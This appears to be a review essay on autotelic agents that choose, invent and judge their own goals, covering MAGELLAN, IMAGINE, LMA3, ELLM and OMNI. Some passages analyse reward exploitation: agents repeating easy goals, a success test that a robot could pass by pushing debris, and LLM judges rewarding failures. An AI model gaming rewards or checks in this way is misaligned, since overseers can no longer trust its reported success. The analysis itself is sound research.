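These results depend on how one measures progress. Colas and colleagues report that in 2018 Veeriah, Oh and Singh computed progress from errors in the agent's estimates of future reward, and found no improvement over choosing goals at random. In CURIOUS, the averages lag behind the agent's true competence, so the agent keeps practising things it has just mastered and is slow to detect that a new skill has become learnable. Engineers also defined the kinds of goal by hand, which makes progress easy to estimate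 because the agent has only a few numbers to track.

### Do people follow learning progress?

People also have to decide what to practise without knowing how fast they will learn. *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) studied these decisions with an online game. On each turn, players saw a monster from one of four families, guessed which of two foods it liked and found out whether they were right. After 15 compulsory turns with each family, they could choose which family to play with on each of the next 250 turns.

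In the easiest family, the monsters differed in a single feature, which determined what they ate. Another family had an additional, irrelevant feature, and in the hardest learnable family, what the monsters ate depended on two features together. The fourth family's preferences were random, so nobody could learn them. The researchers analysed data from 382 players. They had told 196 of them to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test, and had given the other 186 no such goal.

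The players who expected a test spent 37% of their turns on the random family, much more than the 25% expected from choosing evenly. The others spent 23% of their turns on it and 33% on the easiest family. Telling people to learn made them more willing to do difficult things, and they learned slightly more on average, but it also led some of them to work hard on something impossible to learn.

Ten and colleagues then modelled each player's choices as depending on a weighted sum,

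U = w_PC · PC + w_LP · LP,

where PC is the share of correct guesses in the last 15 turns with a family, and LP is the absolute difference between the earlier and later parts of those 15 turns. A higher U makes a choice more likely. A negative w_PC means that the player tends to pick families on which they do badly, and a positive w_LP that they pick families on which their performance is changing. The model with both terms fitted better than one with either term alone, for 71% of the players who expected a test and 74% of the others.

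The two weights were uncorrelated and seemed to have different effects. Players driven mainly by low scores preferred difficult families, including the random one. Those driven mainly by progress also preferred difficult families but spent less time on the random one. Of the progress-driven players, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those driven by low scores.

This fits the theory well, but I would not take it as evidence that following progress caused the better results, because the researchers grouped people by the choices they made while learning. Someone who is good at working out the rules will see more progress on the hard family and so have more of a signal to follow. Chance also produces some apparent progress on the random family, because the measure is absolute and covers only 15 turns.

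A second study supports this. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and Mars let people explore environments with learnable but noisy sequences of events. People were more likely to stay in an environment when they were making more progress there. When they left, expected progress and the novelty of an environment's appearance both affected where they went next. People seem to use progress alongside novelty and difficulty, whereas most of the artificial agents described here use progress and some random exploration.

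### MAGELLAN and 25,000 goals in language

When goals are sentences, an agent can have far more of them than it can keep track of. It could test itself on every goal at regular intervals, but this soon takes too many attempts. At 2,048 tests per goal, the number in Gaven and colleagues' settings, one check of 25,000 goals would take 51 million attempts. The agent could instead update its estimate for a goal only when it practises that goal. This requires no extra attempts, but the agent then doesn't detect when practising one goal makes it better at another. Most goals would also have very short records, since even 500,000 attempts, spread evenly over 25,000 goals, is only 20 each.

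Designers usually deal with this by sorting the goals into groups and tracking progress for each group, as in CURIOUS. That requires someone who knows which goals belong together. MAGELLAN learns this from the agent's successes and failures.

The agent is Flan-T5, a language model with 248 million parameters, which is small by current standards. It acts in a text-based world called Little-Zoo. Each goal combines an instruction, such as "grow lion", with the objects in the scene. To grow a plant, the agent has to fetch water and release it on a seed. It can then feed the grown plant to a baby herbivore, and the grown herbivore to a baby carnivore. Growing a lion takes at least ten actions, and the agent may use no more than 15. If the scene has no water, the goal is impossible.

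MAGELLAN adds a competence estimator to this agent. It works as follows.

1. The estimator reads the goal and the scene with a copy of the same language model, which turns them into a list of numbers. A small neural network then converts the numbers into a probability of success, C_θ(g), where θ stands for the estimator's weights.
2. After each attempt, the agent stores the goal and whether it succeeded. The estimator trains on the 5,000 most recent results, with more weight on the newest. Because similar goals produce similar numbers, a success at growing carrots also raises the estimate for growing tomatoes.
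3. The system saves a copy of the estimator's weights each time they change, and keeps the last 100 copies.
4. To measure progress on any goal, it runs the current estimator and the oldest saved one on that goal and takes the absolute difference, |C_θ(now)(g) − C_θ(before)(g)|.
5. The agent chooses goals in proportion to this difference, with a share of random choices that starts at 100% and falls to 20%.

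The system can use the saved weights to estimate how well an earlier version of the agent would have done at a goal the agent has never tried. A record of past attempts cannot provide this estimate.

In the main experiment, the agent had 500,000 attempts and a pool of 25,000 goals. Of the goals, 80% were impossible, 16% involved picking something up, 3.2% growing a plant, 0.7% growing a herbivore and 0.1%, or about 30 goals, growing a carnivore. Gaven and colleagues ran the experiment eight times, each with a different random seed. They compared MAGELLAN with choosing goals at random, using a separate record for each goal, and using a record for each of five groups defined by an expert, one of which contained all the impossible goals.

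MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groups that reached at least 90% success in every category. The agent with expert groups also reached this level, and it learned faster. Its estimates of competence were about as accurate as MAGELLAN's, but its random exploration was far more efficient. It chose a group at random and then a goal within it, so one random choice in five was a carnivore goal, compared with about one in 800 for MAGELLAN, which chose among all 25,000 goals. The expert had in effect told the agent with groups which goals were impossible, and Gaven and colleagues note that the grouped methods would fail completely without this information.

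They also tested the estimates on goals the agent had never practised. The table gives the average gap between predicted and actual success during training, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Type of goal | MAGELLAN | Separate record for each goal | Expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick something up | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
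| Average | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

The separate records scored perfectly on carnivores by accident. They assign a competence of zero to any unseen goal, and the agent that used them never learned to grow a carnivore, so this estimate was correct. MAGELLAN and the expert groups both overestimated how well their agents would do with unfamiliar carnivore goals.

In another test, the researchers replaced all the goals with new ones at ten points during training and continued for 50,000 attempts each time. When the agent was still learning to grow carnivores, MAGELLAN identified the new carnivore goals as promising and did about as well as the expert groups. When the agent had stopped improving on everything, all the methods had to rely on random exploration because there was no progress to follow, and the agent found something learnable sooner with the expert groups.

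### Why the estimator has to learn

Gaven and colleagues tested whether it was enough to train only the small network on top of the language model and leave the model's weights alone, since the model already has a great deal of information about lions, carrots and water. The agent's policy continued to learn as before, but the estimator had to use the language model's original representation of each goal. The agent learned to pick things up and grow plants, and then stopped improving. With the full version of MAGELLAN, it went on to herbivores and carnivores.

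(In the full version, the original weights of the language model stay fixed as well, but training changes small sets of additional weights called adapters. The estimator and the policy have separate adapters. When they shared one, the agent learned to grow herbivores but not carnivores.)

Before training, the model's representations of the goals had no visible structure, and the estimator gave nearly every goal about a 50% chance of success. By the end, the representations of possible goals had separated from those of impossible ones, which had clustered by which object was missing. The estimator had to use the agent's results to learn which goals that agent could reach, because what the model had learned from text was not enough.

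### Choosing from a supplied pool

The researchers generated all 25,000 of MAGELLAN's goals in advance by combining instructions with objects, and the environment determined whether each attempt had succeeded. MAGELLAN selects and learns goals but does not generate them, so it meets only part of the definition in Colas and colleagues' survey.

They also made the pool easier than Little-Zoo itself, which has about 19.5 million goals, 92% of them impossible. With so many impossible goals, random exploration took too long to find ones on which the agent could improve. This problem is likely to affect agents that do write their own goals, because a generator that combines words freely can easily produce more impossible goals than possible ones. MAGELLAN could in principle estimate progress on a goal that an agent had just made up, but so far the unfamiliar goals in its tests have all come from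 the same categories as its training goals.

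## Goals expressed in sentences and recombined

MAGELLAN's 25,000 goals were sentences that researchers had put together in advance. An earlier system, IMAGINE, wrote some of its own goals. Its designers chose language because sentences can serve as goals in ways that positions and images can't.

A goal expressed in a sentence can leave out irrelevant details. Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, give the example of going to the garden, which an agent can do whatever the colour of the sky. Words also sort things into categories. An agent that keeps practising with red objects learns to treat a continuous range of shades as "red" because the same word comes up each time.

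Sentences also have parts that an agent can reuse. An agent that has learned to grasp blue objects and to put green objects on a table can often grasp a green object without further practice, an ability known as systematic generalisation. It can also use familiar words to describe an outcome it has never seen. People can pass goals on in sentences too. If someone tells a child "you made the tower fall", the child has a goal for the next attempt and learns that falling towers are worth mentioning.

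### How IMAGINE works

*Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) places IMAGINE in a flat simulated world called Playground. The agent is a hand that can move and grasp things. Each scene contains three objects from 32 types: ten animals, ten plants, ten pieces of furniture, water and food. The hand can make animals grow by bringing them food or water, but plants grow only with water. There are 256 achievable goals, such as "go bottom left", "grasp any animal" and "grow blue lion".

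The agent has a social partner, a program that stands in for a parent but never gives instructions or rewards.

1. The agent picks a sentence as its goal. Once it has started imagining goals, half of its picks come from sentences based on the partner's descriptions and half from sentences it has made up.
2. The partner sets up a scene that contains the objects the goal requires, plus some others.
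3. The agent acts, and stores what happened.
4. The partner describes the result with every true sentence on its list, for example "you grasp red door". The agent removes the "you" and adds "grasp red door" to its known goals.
5. The agent trains its reward function, a neural network that takes a scene and a sentence and answers yes or no. The partner's sentences are examples of "yes". Known goals that the partner did not mention are examples of "no".
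6. The agent makes up new goals by swapping words in known ones.
7. It trains its policy on stored attempts, using the reward function to relabel them with known or imagined goals that they achieved.

The reward function applies the same small network to each object and returns "yes" if at least one object satisfies the sentence. What it learns about "red" from doors therefore also applies to cats.

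When two known sentences differ in exactly one word, the swapping rule treats those two words as interchangeable. Given "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it can turn "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree", which the partner has never said.

### What imagination added

The partner described only 192 of the 256 goals. Colas and colleagues kept the other 64 for testing, including 44 about growing plants. After training, the agent succeeded 95% of the time on goals the partner had described. On the 64 unseen goals, it succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 51% for agents that could not imagine goals.

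The example of growing plants shows where the improvement came from. The agent had learned from the partner that animals grow, but not that plants do. When the researchers first tested it on plants, it brought them food as often as water, as it would for an animal. The reward function already generalised better than the policy and gave a reward only when a plant had grown. Once the agent began to imagine goals like "grow green tree" and practise them, it learned from this reward to bring water more often.

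The reward function was much less reliable on unseen goals. In a separate test, its F1 score, which penalises both missed successes and false alarms and is at most 1, was 0.98 on the partner's goals and 0.64 on unseen ones. The agent still improved, but it did not learn to achieve goals about flowers, because the partner never used the word "flower" and so the agent could not imagine such goals.

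The researchers also varied the imagined goals. An ideal generator that proposed exactly the 64 test goals did no better on them than word-swapping. Removing half of the imagined goals still left a significant benefit, which extended to similar goals that the agent had not imagined. But when the researchers doubled the number of useless goals by adding random strings of words, the agent no longer did significantly better than one without imagination.

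The design of the policy mattered even more. IMAGINE's policy, like its reward function, processes each object with the same network. With a policy that processed the whole scene at once, success on unseen goals fell to 15% with imagination and 17% without. Imagination did not help this policy because an agent benefits from imagining a goal only if it can already make some sense of it.

### Opening the parsley

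The swapping rule produces 136 new sentences when applied to all 192 of the partner's sentences. Of these, 56 are achievable, or 41% (the figure in the paper is 45%). Another 12 are ungrammatical, such as "grasp red blue thing". The remaining 68 are grammatical but impossible in Playground, and most are about growing furniture or supplies, such as "grow red lamp".

*Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) considers what the rule would do in a simulated kitchen. The rule would combine "cut the apple", "pick up the apple" and "cut the parsley" into "pick up the parsley", which makes sense. But it could also turn "find the parsley" into "open the parsley", because an agent that knows "find the fridge" and "open the fridge" would treat "find" and "open" as interchangeable.

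The rule fails because it treats two words as interchangeable everywhere if they share one context. An agent can find almost anything, but it can open only things that have an inside and some way to get at it. The rule doesn't represent this difference, so the agent has to discover it by trying, and IMAGINE has no way to drop a goal that never works. Colas and colleagues suggested training several reward functions and discarding imagined goals for which their outputs differ, but left this for future work.

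Some impossible goals are still worth trying. IMAGINE tried to feed furniture, which its designers compare to a child feeding a doll. This was reasonable because the agent had seen animals grow and didn't know that lamps are different. The goal "Grasp red blue thing" can't be justified in this way.

Even when the rule works, it can only recombine the words and sentence patterns it already has. In the kitchen, the researchers had listed 69 goals by combining each action with each suitable object. The list already contained every sensible sentence the rule could make from those goals, so the rule could not have come up with "tidy up the kitchen". The 2023 paper gives this limit as a reason for its own system, LMA3, which replaced the hand-built parts with a language model.

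### From social speech to inner speech

IMAGINE's designers drew on the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky. Jean Piaget had noticed that young children talk to themselves about what they are doing. Vygotsky argued that they use this speech to form plans and goals, and observed that they talk to themselves more when a task is harder.

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022), in *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI*, describe Vygotsky's account of where inner speech comes from. A parent helping with a jigsaw puzzle might tell the child to look for the corners first. With such help, the child can do more than she could alone. Later she says similar things aloud to herself, which psychologists call private speech. This gradually becomes shorter and quieter until it is silent inner speech. She has built a model of her helper and can produce the guidance when nobody is there.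 As evidence that adults still rely on inner speech, the paper cites a study in which giving people a speaking task seemed to impair their spatial orientation.

The paper proposes that machines develop in a similar way. An agent would first learn from the language it receives, as when the word "red" changes how its policy represents colours. It would then learn to produce such language itself, including descriptions of its own behaviour, plans, explanations and goals. IMAGINE, one of the paper's examples, at first relies on the partner to say what it has achieved, but the reward function gradually takes over this role.

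One of the IMAGINE experiments supports the comparison. The researchers made the partner available for only 10% of attempts. When these attempts were spread throughout training, agents with imagination did about as well on unseen goals as agents without it that always had a partner. When they all came at the beginning, the agents with imagination did significantly better than the agents that always had a partner, so early descriptions were enough for them to continue alone.

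The comparison works less well for inventing goals, because IMAGINE doesn't learn this from its partner; its designers wrote the swapping rule. In *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) rate several systems against a list of children's abilities and mark IMAGINE as lacking internalisation. Colas and Oudeyer co-wrote both this paper and the one that uses IMAGINE as an example of internalised language. IMAGINE seems to internalise its partner's judgements but not its partner's way of coming up with things to say.

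### Whose goals are they?

Every word in IMAGINE's goals comes from its partner, so one could object that an agent like this has absorbed its goals from a culture and that they are not really its own. The 2022 paper accepts part of the premise, saying that imagined goals reuse a culture's categories and so carry over its biases about what deserves attention.

The usual reply is that human goals are cultural too. In the LMA3 paper, Colas and colleagues point out that other people influence most of the goals we care about, such as finishing college or learning the piano, and argue that an agent learning in isolation can't be expected to arrive at them. Sigaud and colleagues add that an agent free of all outside influence would be useless and perhaps dangerous. They prefer a weaker autonomy, in which an agent sets its own goals and learns from its own signals, but people can still teach it and,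 through teaching, limit what it pursues. Children are autonomous in roughly this sense, since adults can influence but not fully control them.

On this view, how a social partner influences the agent matters more than where the agent's goals come from. Colas and colleagues object in their survey that reinforcement learning usually treats social interaction as direct teaching, which deprives the agent of all autonomy. In IMAGINE, the partner describes what happened, and the agent decides what to do next.

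The reply answers the general objection, because if a cultural origin disqualified a goal, hardly any human goal would count as a person's own. It is a weaker defence of IMAGINE. Someone who takes up the piano because her parents play can decide that she dislikes it and stop, or come to care about it for reasons of her own. IMAGINE draws its goals at random from its lists and can't reject any of them. The 2022 paper calls for agents that go further, testing what they have absorbed against their own experience and revising it. It warns that culture can otherwise close off promising ideas, as belief in an Earth-centred universe did in astronomy.

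### Boiling water in ScienceWorld

Playground has few actions and short goals. In *A Song of Ice and Fire*, Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tested language-based autotelic agents in a harder setting, the kitchen of a text-based simulation called ScienceWorld. The agent reads a description of the room and picks from about 800 valid actions at each step. The researchers were interested in 14 goals leading up to freezing and boiling water. Each goal is a phrase such as "a substance called water", and the agent achieves it when the phrase appears word for word in the description of the room, so the scoring is exact and the agent doesn't have to learn it.

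In the basic version, the agent picks a goal at random from those it has already come across. After each attempt, a simulated partner tells it which of the 14 goals it achieved. When the agent learns from stored attempts, it first picks a goal and then an attempt relevant to that goal, so rare goals get as much practice as common ones. The researchers changed these components and ran each version ten times. "Hard" goals require the agent to get water first.

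| Version | Average score, all goals | Average score, hard goals |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 72 | 51 |
| Random actions after each goal | 80 | 59 |
| Sometimes a second goal after the first | 64 | 38 |
| Both of these additions | 78 | 55 |
| Both, and a preference for goals of medium difficulty | 87 | 76 |
| Common goals replayed more often than rare ones | 50 | 17 |
| No descriptions from the partner | 4 | 0 |
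| Partner describes everything | 0 | 0 |
| Goals from a supplied list with 100 nonsense goals added | 68 | 42 |

The agent needed selective descriptions from its partner. Without descriptions, it learned only when it happened to achieve the goal it was pursuing, which was rare. An agent acting at random for 800,000 steps never achieved a hard goal. (The version without descriptions also stored its attempts differently, which may explain part of its drop in performance.) With a partner that described everything, the agent collected about 50,000 goals, many of them about containers inside other containers, and almost never practised the 14 that counted. IMAGINE's partner could mention everything on its list without causing this problem because the designers had already cut the list to 192 sentences.

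Replaying rare goals often enough was also important, because easy goals produce far more stored attempts than hard ones, and the imbalance grows as the agent masters the easy ones.

Choosing goals of medium difficulty helped but was not essential. With both additions, the agent scored 78 overall when it chose goals at random and 87 when it preferred medium difficulty. The difference on hard goals looks larger, but those scores varied so much between runs that it could easily be chance. An agent that happened to find water early had a large advantage. The preference for medium difficulty also has the coin-toss problem, and Teodorescu and colleagues suggest choosing goals by learning progress as a next step.

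The nonsense goals, phrases like "a substance called" followed by a made-up word, did little harm. This seems to conflict with IMAGINE, where adding nonsense removed the benefit of imagination. Scoring may explain the difference. In ScienceWorld, a made-up substance never appears in the room's description, so the agent never gets a reward for it, and pursuing it at least leads to varied behaviour. IMAGINE's learned reward function can wrongly reward a meaningless sentence and train the policy on the mistake.

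The study did not test recombination, because its agents chose only from goals they had already achieved or that the researchers supplied. The evidence that recombining sentences helps therefore still comes mainly from Playground. Teodorescu and colleagues suggested that a pretrained language model could describe what an agent had done and imagine goals it had not seen. IMAGINE's designers had avoided such models because they wanted an agent that, like a child, starts without knowing the language.

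## Language models as generators, describers and judges of goals

LMA3 uses a pretrained language model for three parts of the autotelic loop: describing what the agent has done, proposing what it should try next, and judging whether it succeeded. Colas and colleagues regard the model as a crude stand-in for other people, because the text it was trained on reflects what people find worth doing.

### One model, three jobs

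LMA3 acts in CookingWorld, a text-only kitchen with seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients. An episode lasts 25 steps. At each step the agent picks one of the 30 to 50 available actions, such as opening the fridge or dicing a red apple. The kitchen starts the same in every episode, and an action always has the same effect. Colas and colleagues ran each version of the agent with five random seeds, for 10,000 episodes per run. The language model was the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which powered ChatGPT.

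1. Describe. After each episode, the model reads the full record and lists up to ten goals that the agent achieved, with the step at which it achieved each one. The prompt asks for the most "interesting, impressive, novel or creative" ones. This is hindsight relabelling in words.
2. Judge. In a separate call, the model reads the record again and answers yes or no for the goal the agent was pursuing, for each of its subgoals, and for each goal from the first step. The second reading is there to catch achievements that the model made up.
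3. Store. For each confirmed description, the agent saves the actions that led to it. If it already has a sequence for that goal, it keeps the shorter one.
4. Propose. For the first 4,000 episodes, the agent draws goals at random from those it has stored. After that, the model sees the previous episode and up to 60 of the stored goals, and combines two to four of them into a new one.
5. Attempt. The agent replays the stored sequences one after another. It sometimes cuts the last one short, and it fills the remaining steps with random actions, favouring those it has rarely taken.

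In one example, the model proposed rearranging a yellow apple and a yellow potato inside the kitchen cupboard. It broke this goal into picking up the apple, taking the potato, and putting each in the cupboard.

The policy is therefore a lookup table, which would stop working if someone moved the knife. Colas and colleagues chose it to save money. One run cost about $240 in calls to the model, and they estimated that training a neural network able to handle changes would take about a hundred times as many episodes.

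### What the agent found in the kitchen

LMA3 collected about 9,000 distinct goal descriptions per run, compared with the 69 that the researchers had written by hand. Some use ideas missing from the kitchen's vocabulary, such as "waste food" and "refrigerate the yellow apple". But the count includes different phrasings of the same goal, such as "grab the knife" and "pick up the knife", and a kitchen with 18 objects can't contain 9,000 different skills.

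To measure variety more carefully, Colas and colleagues grouped goals by their first word and borrowed a formula from ecology, where it measures the diversity of species:

D^q = (Σ p_s^q)^(1/(1−q)),

where p_s is the share of goals that start with word *s*. With *q* at 0, this is the number of different first words. As *q* approaches 1, it becomes a count that gives rare words less weight. If one verb starts 91% of the goals and nine others start 1% each, the first measure is 10 and the second only about 1.7. Synonyms still inflate both.

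At the end of training, they also searched the agent's stored action sequences with a program that recognises the 69 handwritten goals exactly, and found sequences that achieved 98% of them. However, the agent had not always described these sequences in a way that would let it achieve the goals on request.

| Version | Handwritten goals found | Variety of the agent's own goals |
|---|---|---|
| Full LMA3 | 98% | Highest |
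| Plain examples in the describing prompt | 99% | Lower |
| Plain examples, no proposed goals | 98% | Slightly lower still |
| Plain examples, no step-by-step reasoning | 96% | Much lower |
| Handwritten goals with exact scoring | 100% | Fixed at 69 goals |

The middle column barely changes, so the 98% is poor evidence that any particular component helps. An agent that never received a proposed goal did equally well.

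The variety of goals depended more on the describing prompt than on the component that proposes goals, which increased variety only slightly. In the plain version, the prompt contained 11 examples like "roast a white onion". For the full version, the researchers replaced them with more abstract human-written examples, such as "find out whether the keyholder has something on it". This produced a lasting increase in variety and in the share of goals that combine several actions. It also led the agent to use slightly more category words like "ingredient".

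The proposed goals were narrow. Nearly all were recipes, which differed in their ingredients or in being vegetarian or colourful. Colas and colleagues attribute this to the kitchen, which offers little else to do. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same model in the same kitchen described the agent as packing potatoes and apples in the dishwasher. The model can base its proposals on what people usually do with food, but its descriptions have to cover whatever the agent did, including random actions.

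### A judge that is wrong nine times in a hundred

Colas and colleagues checked the model's verdicts against human labels on 100 attempts, 56 of them successful. The model rejected 9% of the successes and accepted 9% of the failures.

This sounds accurate enough, but an agent learns from the attempts that its judge accepts, and how many of those are real depends on how often it succeeds. Suppose it makes 1,000 attempts at difficult goals and 100 truly succeed. The judge accepts 91 of the successes. It also accepts 9% of the 900 failures, which is 81. Of the 172 accepted attempts, 47% are false. In general,

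false share = (1 − p)·f / [(1 − p)·f + p·(1 − m)],

where *p* is the true success rate, *f* the chance that the judge accepts a failure, and *m* the chance that it rejects a success.

| True success rate | Share of accepted successes that are false |
|---|---|
| 56%, as in the test | 7% |
| 30% | 19% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 1% | 91% |

The judge is least reliable on goals the agent has hardly begun to reach, which are the ones the agent most needs to learn. The calculation assumes that the error rates stay the same for hard goals, but they may well be higher. The 9% is also a rough estimate, since it comes from about four mistakes on 44 failures. A true rate from 4% to 21% would be compatible with that, so at a 10% success rate, between about a quarter and two thirds of the successes the judge reports would be false.

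LMA3 is partly protected because most of what it stores comes from descriptions of things the agent has just done, which are more likely to be true than a claim to have reached a hard goal. The second reading would also help if its mistakes were independent of those in the first. If two independent judges each had a 9% error rate and both had to say yes, the false share would fall from 47% to 8%. But the same model does both readings, so it may misread the same passage twice.

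Once the judge accepts a false success, the storage rule tends to keep it. Suppose the agent has a correct five-action sequence for slicing and frying a potato, and the judge then accepts a three-action sequence that only slices it. The agent keeps the shorter sequence and loses the correct one. The rule favours mistakes that leave out a step, because they make the sequence shorter. The kitchen is deterministic, so replaying the sequence produces much the same record, and the judge is likely to accept it again.

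The agent also builds new goals from the false skill. If one stored skill in ten is false, a chain of four skills has a 34% chance of including at least one false skill. Colas and colleagues used the same judge to measure how well the agent had mastered its own goals, so those success rates include the judge's mistakes.

The prompt contains another source of error. In one of its worked examples, the agent slices a potato at step 85, but the sample answer gives step 84. LMA3 saves the actions up to the stated step, so with an answer like this it would save a sequence for cutting a potato that stops just before the cut.

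An agent that chose its goals by learning progress would also be misled by goals it can never reach. Its measured competence would be 0.09 + 0.82·p, where p is its true success rate, so it would seem to reach such a goal 9% of the time, and random variation in that record would look like progress.

Other experiments suggest that accepting failures does more harm than rejecting successes. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) tested this by randomly corrupting the rewards of an agent that used hindsight relabelling. False rewards hurt learning badly, while missing rewards did much less harm. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) reached the same conclusion by comparing agents that received some false rewards for following instructions with agents that received no such rewards. An agent can earn a missed reward on a later attempt, but a false reward gives it a reason to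 repeat the wrong behaviour.

However, agents can still learn from an imperfect judge. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) trained agents using only rewards from a model that compares images with text. The agents' true performance rose along with their judged performance, although a gap remained. Within its training budget, the paper reports no case in which true performance fell while judged performance kept rising.

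### ELLM pays for following suggestions

*Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to suggest goals but not to judge them. Its method, ELLM, has an agent explore to prepare it for later tasks. The main test environment is Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. At each step, a program describes what the agent sees and carries, and the language model Codex generates suggestions such as "chop tree" in response to the question "What do you do?" The researchers deliberately gave the agent a wide choice of actions, with 260 verb-noun combinations, including eating a zombie.

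A captioning program then describes what the agent did. A second, smaller language model turns the caption *c* and each suggestion g_i into lists of numbers, E(c) and E(g_i), and the reward is

r = max_i cos(E(c), E(g_i)) if this exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise.

The cosine measures how similar the two texts are. The agent gets a reward for carrying out each current suggestion, but only once per episode. Without that restriction, it learned to repeat a few easy goals.

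ELLM agents unlocked about six of Crafter's achievements per episode. Agents that explored by seeking novelty unlocked fewer than three, and agents with exact rewards for sensible goals unlocked nine. Of Codex's suggestions, 65% were sensible and possible at that moment, but about a third of the rewards went to actions that made no sense. Codex also never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, so the agent had no encouragement to learn a skill that mining stone depends on.

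Du and colleagues also replaced the exact captions with ones from a trained captioner. The captioner confused achievements that share a word, so an agent that chopped a tree often got the reward for chopping grass as well. Performance dropped but remained relatively good.

The second test of ELLM took place in a simulated house where a robot has to put misplaced objects away. The language model answered yes or no to whether each object belonged in each place. It correctly rejected at least 87% of the wrong places, but its accuracy on the right ones ranged from 50% to 88% across four rooms. ELLM did better than the other exploration methods in three of the four rooms, and its lead was clearest in the two where the model's answers were most accurate.

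An ELLM agent is only partly autotelic. In one version, the language model's suggested goals affect only the reward, and the policy doesn't receive them. This agent follows a reward shaped by the language model without representing a goal of its own, yet it explored about as well as the version whose policy received the goals.

### Asking a model what is interesting

Learning progress measures whether an agent is getting better at a task, but not whether the task is worth getting better at. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that endlessly rearranges silverware into slightly new patterns. To avoid this, OMNI asks a language model which tasks people would find interesting, given what the agent can already do. The agent still chooses tasks by learning progress, but OMNI multiplies the weight of each task the model labels boring by 0.001.

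In Crafter, the researchers picked 15 tasks as interesting, then added 90 "boring" ones, such as collecting several pieces of wood, that repeated them, and 1,023 that the agent always failed. The second world, BabyAI, is a grid of rooms with 1,364 possible sequences of instructions. The third, a realistic 3D kitchen called AI2-THOR, has no fixed list of tasks, and GPT-4 invents them during training. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs.

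| World | OMNI | Learning progress only | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all tasks | 82 | 55 | 4 |
| Crafter, the 15 interesting tasks | 14 | 9 | 3 |
| BabyAI | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| AI2-THOR | 13 | 2 | 0 |

OMNI agents also learned more of the boring tasks, presumably because an agent has to collect a lot of wood before it can mine iron.

In Crafter, the model's choices worked nearly as well as the researchers' own list of interesting tasks. But the researchers had defined a "boring" task as a repeat with a different number, and in follow-up tests as a synonym or a combination of other tasks. These experiments show that a language model can recognise redundancy. They don't test the harder question of whether it can tell which of two new and different skills is more worthwhile.

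The AI2-THOR comparison is also uneven, because Zhang and colleagues evaluated each method on the tasks it had sampled. OMNI's tasks came from GPT-4, which had information about what the agent could do, while the other two methods drew random sequences of up to ten conditions. The result shows that GPT-4 proposes learnable tasks far more often than random sampling does.

GPT-4 also wrote the test of success for each of these tasks, as a sequence of states. For "Slice the potato with the knife", the sequence was a visible potato, a visible knife and a sliced potato. A program can check these states without error, but they don't require the agent to have used the knife.

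Evidence from outside reinforcement learning suggests that a model's sense of interest is less varied than people's. *A Matter of Interest* (2025) compared ratings of mathematics problems by people and by language models. The models captured some features of human judgement, but generally missed how much people differ from one another. Their ratings of interest also tended to follow their ratings of difficulty closely, which was much less true of people. An agent guided by such ratings might take a harder problem for a more interesting one. (A separate line of work, including *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), compares the goals that models and people actually choose.)

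Zhang and colleagues expect a model of interestingness to fail if someone trains a generator to satisfy it, because the generator would find whatever the model wrongly scores as interesting. They suggest regularly correcting the model with human feedback.

### Writing the world along with the goal

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) extends the method from tasks to whole environments. The language model reads a few similar tasks from an archive, including ones the agent failed, and describes a new one. It then writes Python code for a simulated world, a reward function and a separate test of success. If the code doesn't run, the model can try up to five times to repair it. In another call, the model compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it isn't interesting enough. A simulated robot then trains on the task, starting from the policy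 it learned for the most similar one. If the robot fails, the model can modify the task so that the robot can try again.

In one run with training, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed six. After learning to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, it was given a bridge with both and crossed that too. The most imaginative tasks, such as waiting tables in a busy restaurant and clearing a building site, come from a longer run of 200 rounds in which no robot trained and the program counted every task as solved.

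Faldor and colleagues measured the variety of tasks by converting each one into numbers with a text model, reducing these to two dimensions and counting how many cells of a grid the tasks filled. The full system filled significantly more cells than versions without the archive or without the tests of interest. It also had more tasks counted as new, solved and interesting, but a language model judged which were interesting. This measure favours a system that filters its tasks using the same kind of judgement.

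They had first tried having a model that reads images judge pictures of the robot, but it was too inaccurate. The code tests agreed with the judgements of 50 people 72.7% of the time. A program doesn't misread a position, so much of the disagreement probably comes from code that doesn't test what the description says.

In the published code for the building site, the description tells the robot to pick up bricks, metal and planks and put them in the right bins. The robot has no arm, and the code counts an object as picked up when the robot touches it. The bins are solid blocks, and an object counts as placed when it touches the right one. A robot that pushed all the debris against the right bins and drove back to its starting point would pass the success test. That test relies on the reward function's record of placed objects, although Faldor and colleagues argue that a separate success test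 is less open to exploitation because the robot doesn't train on it.

### Have newer systems fixed the judge?

Judges have improved since 2023, but mostly by becoming stricter. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared language-model judges with experts who labelled web agents' attempts at tasks. No judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the attempts each one accepted had failed. The paper warns that an agent trained on accepted attempts would learn to produce the failures too. Handwritten rules, by contrast, rejected many successful attempts over trivial differences.

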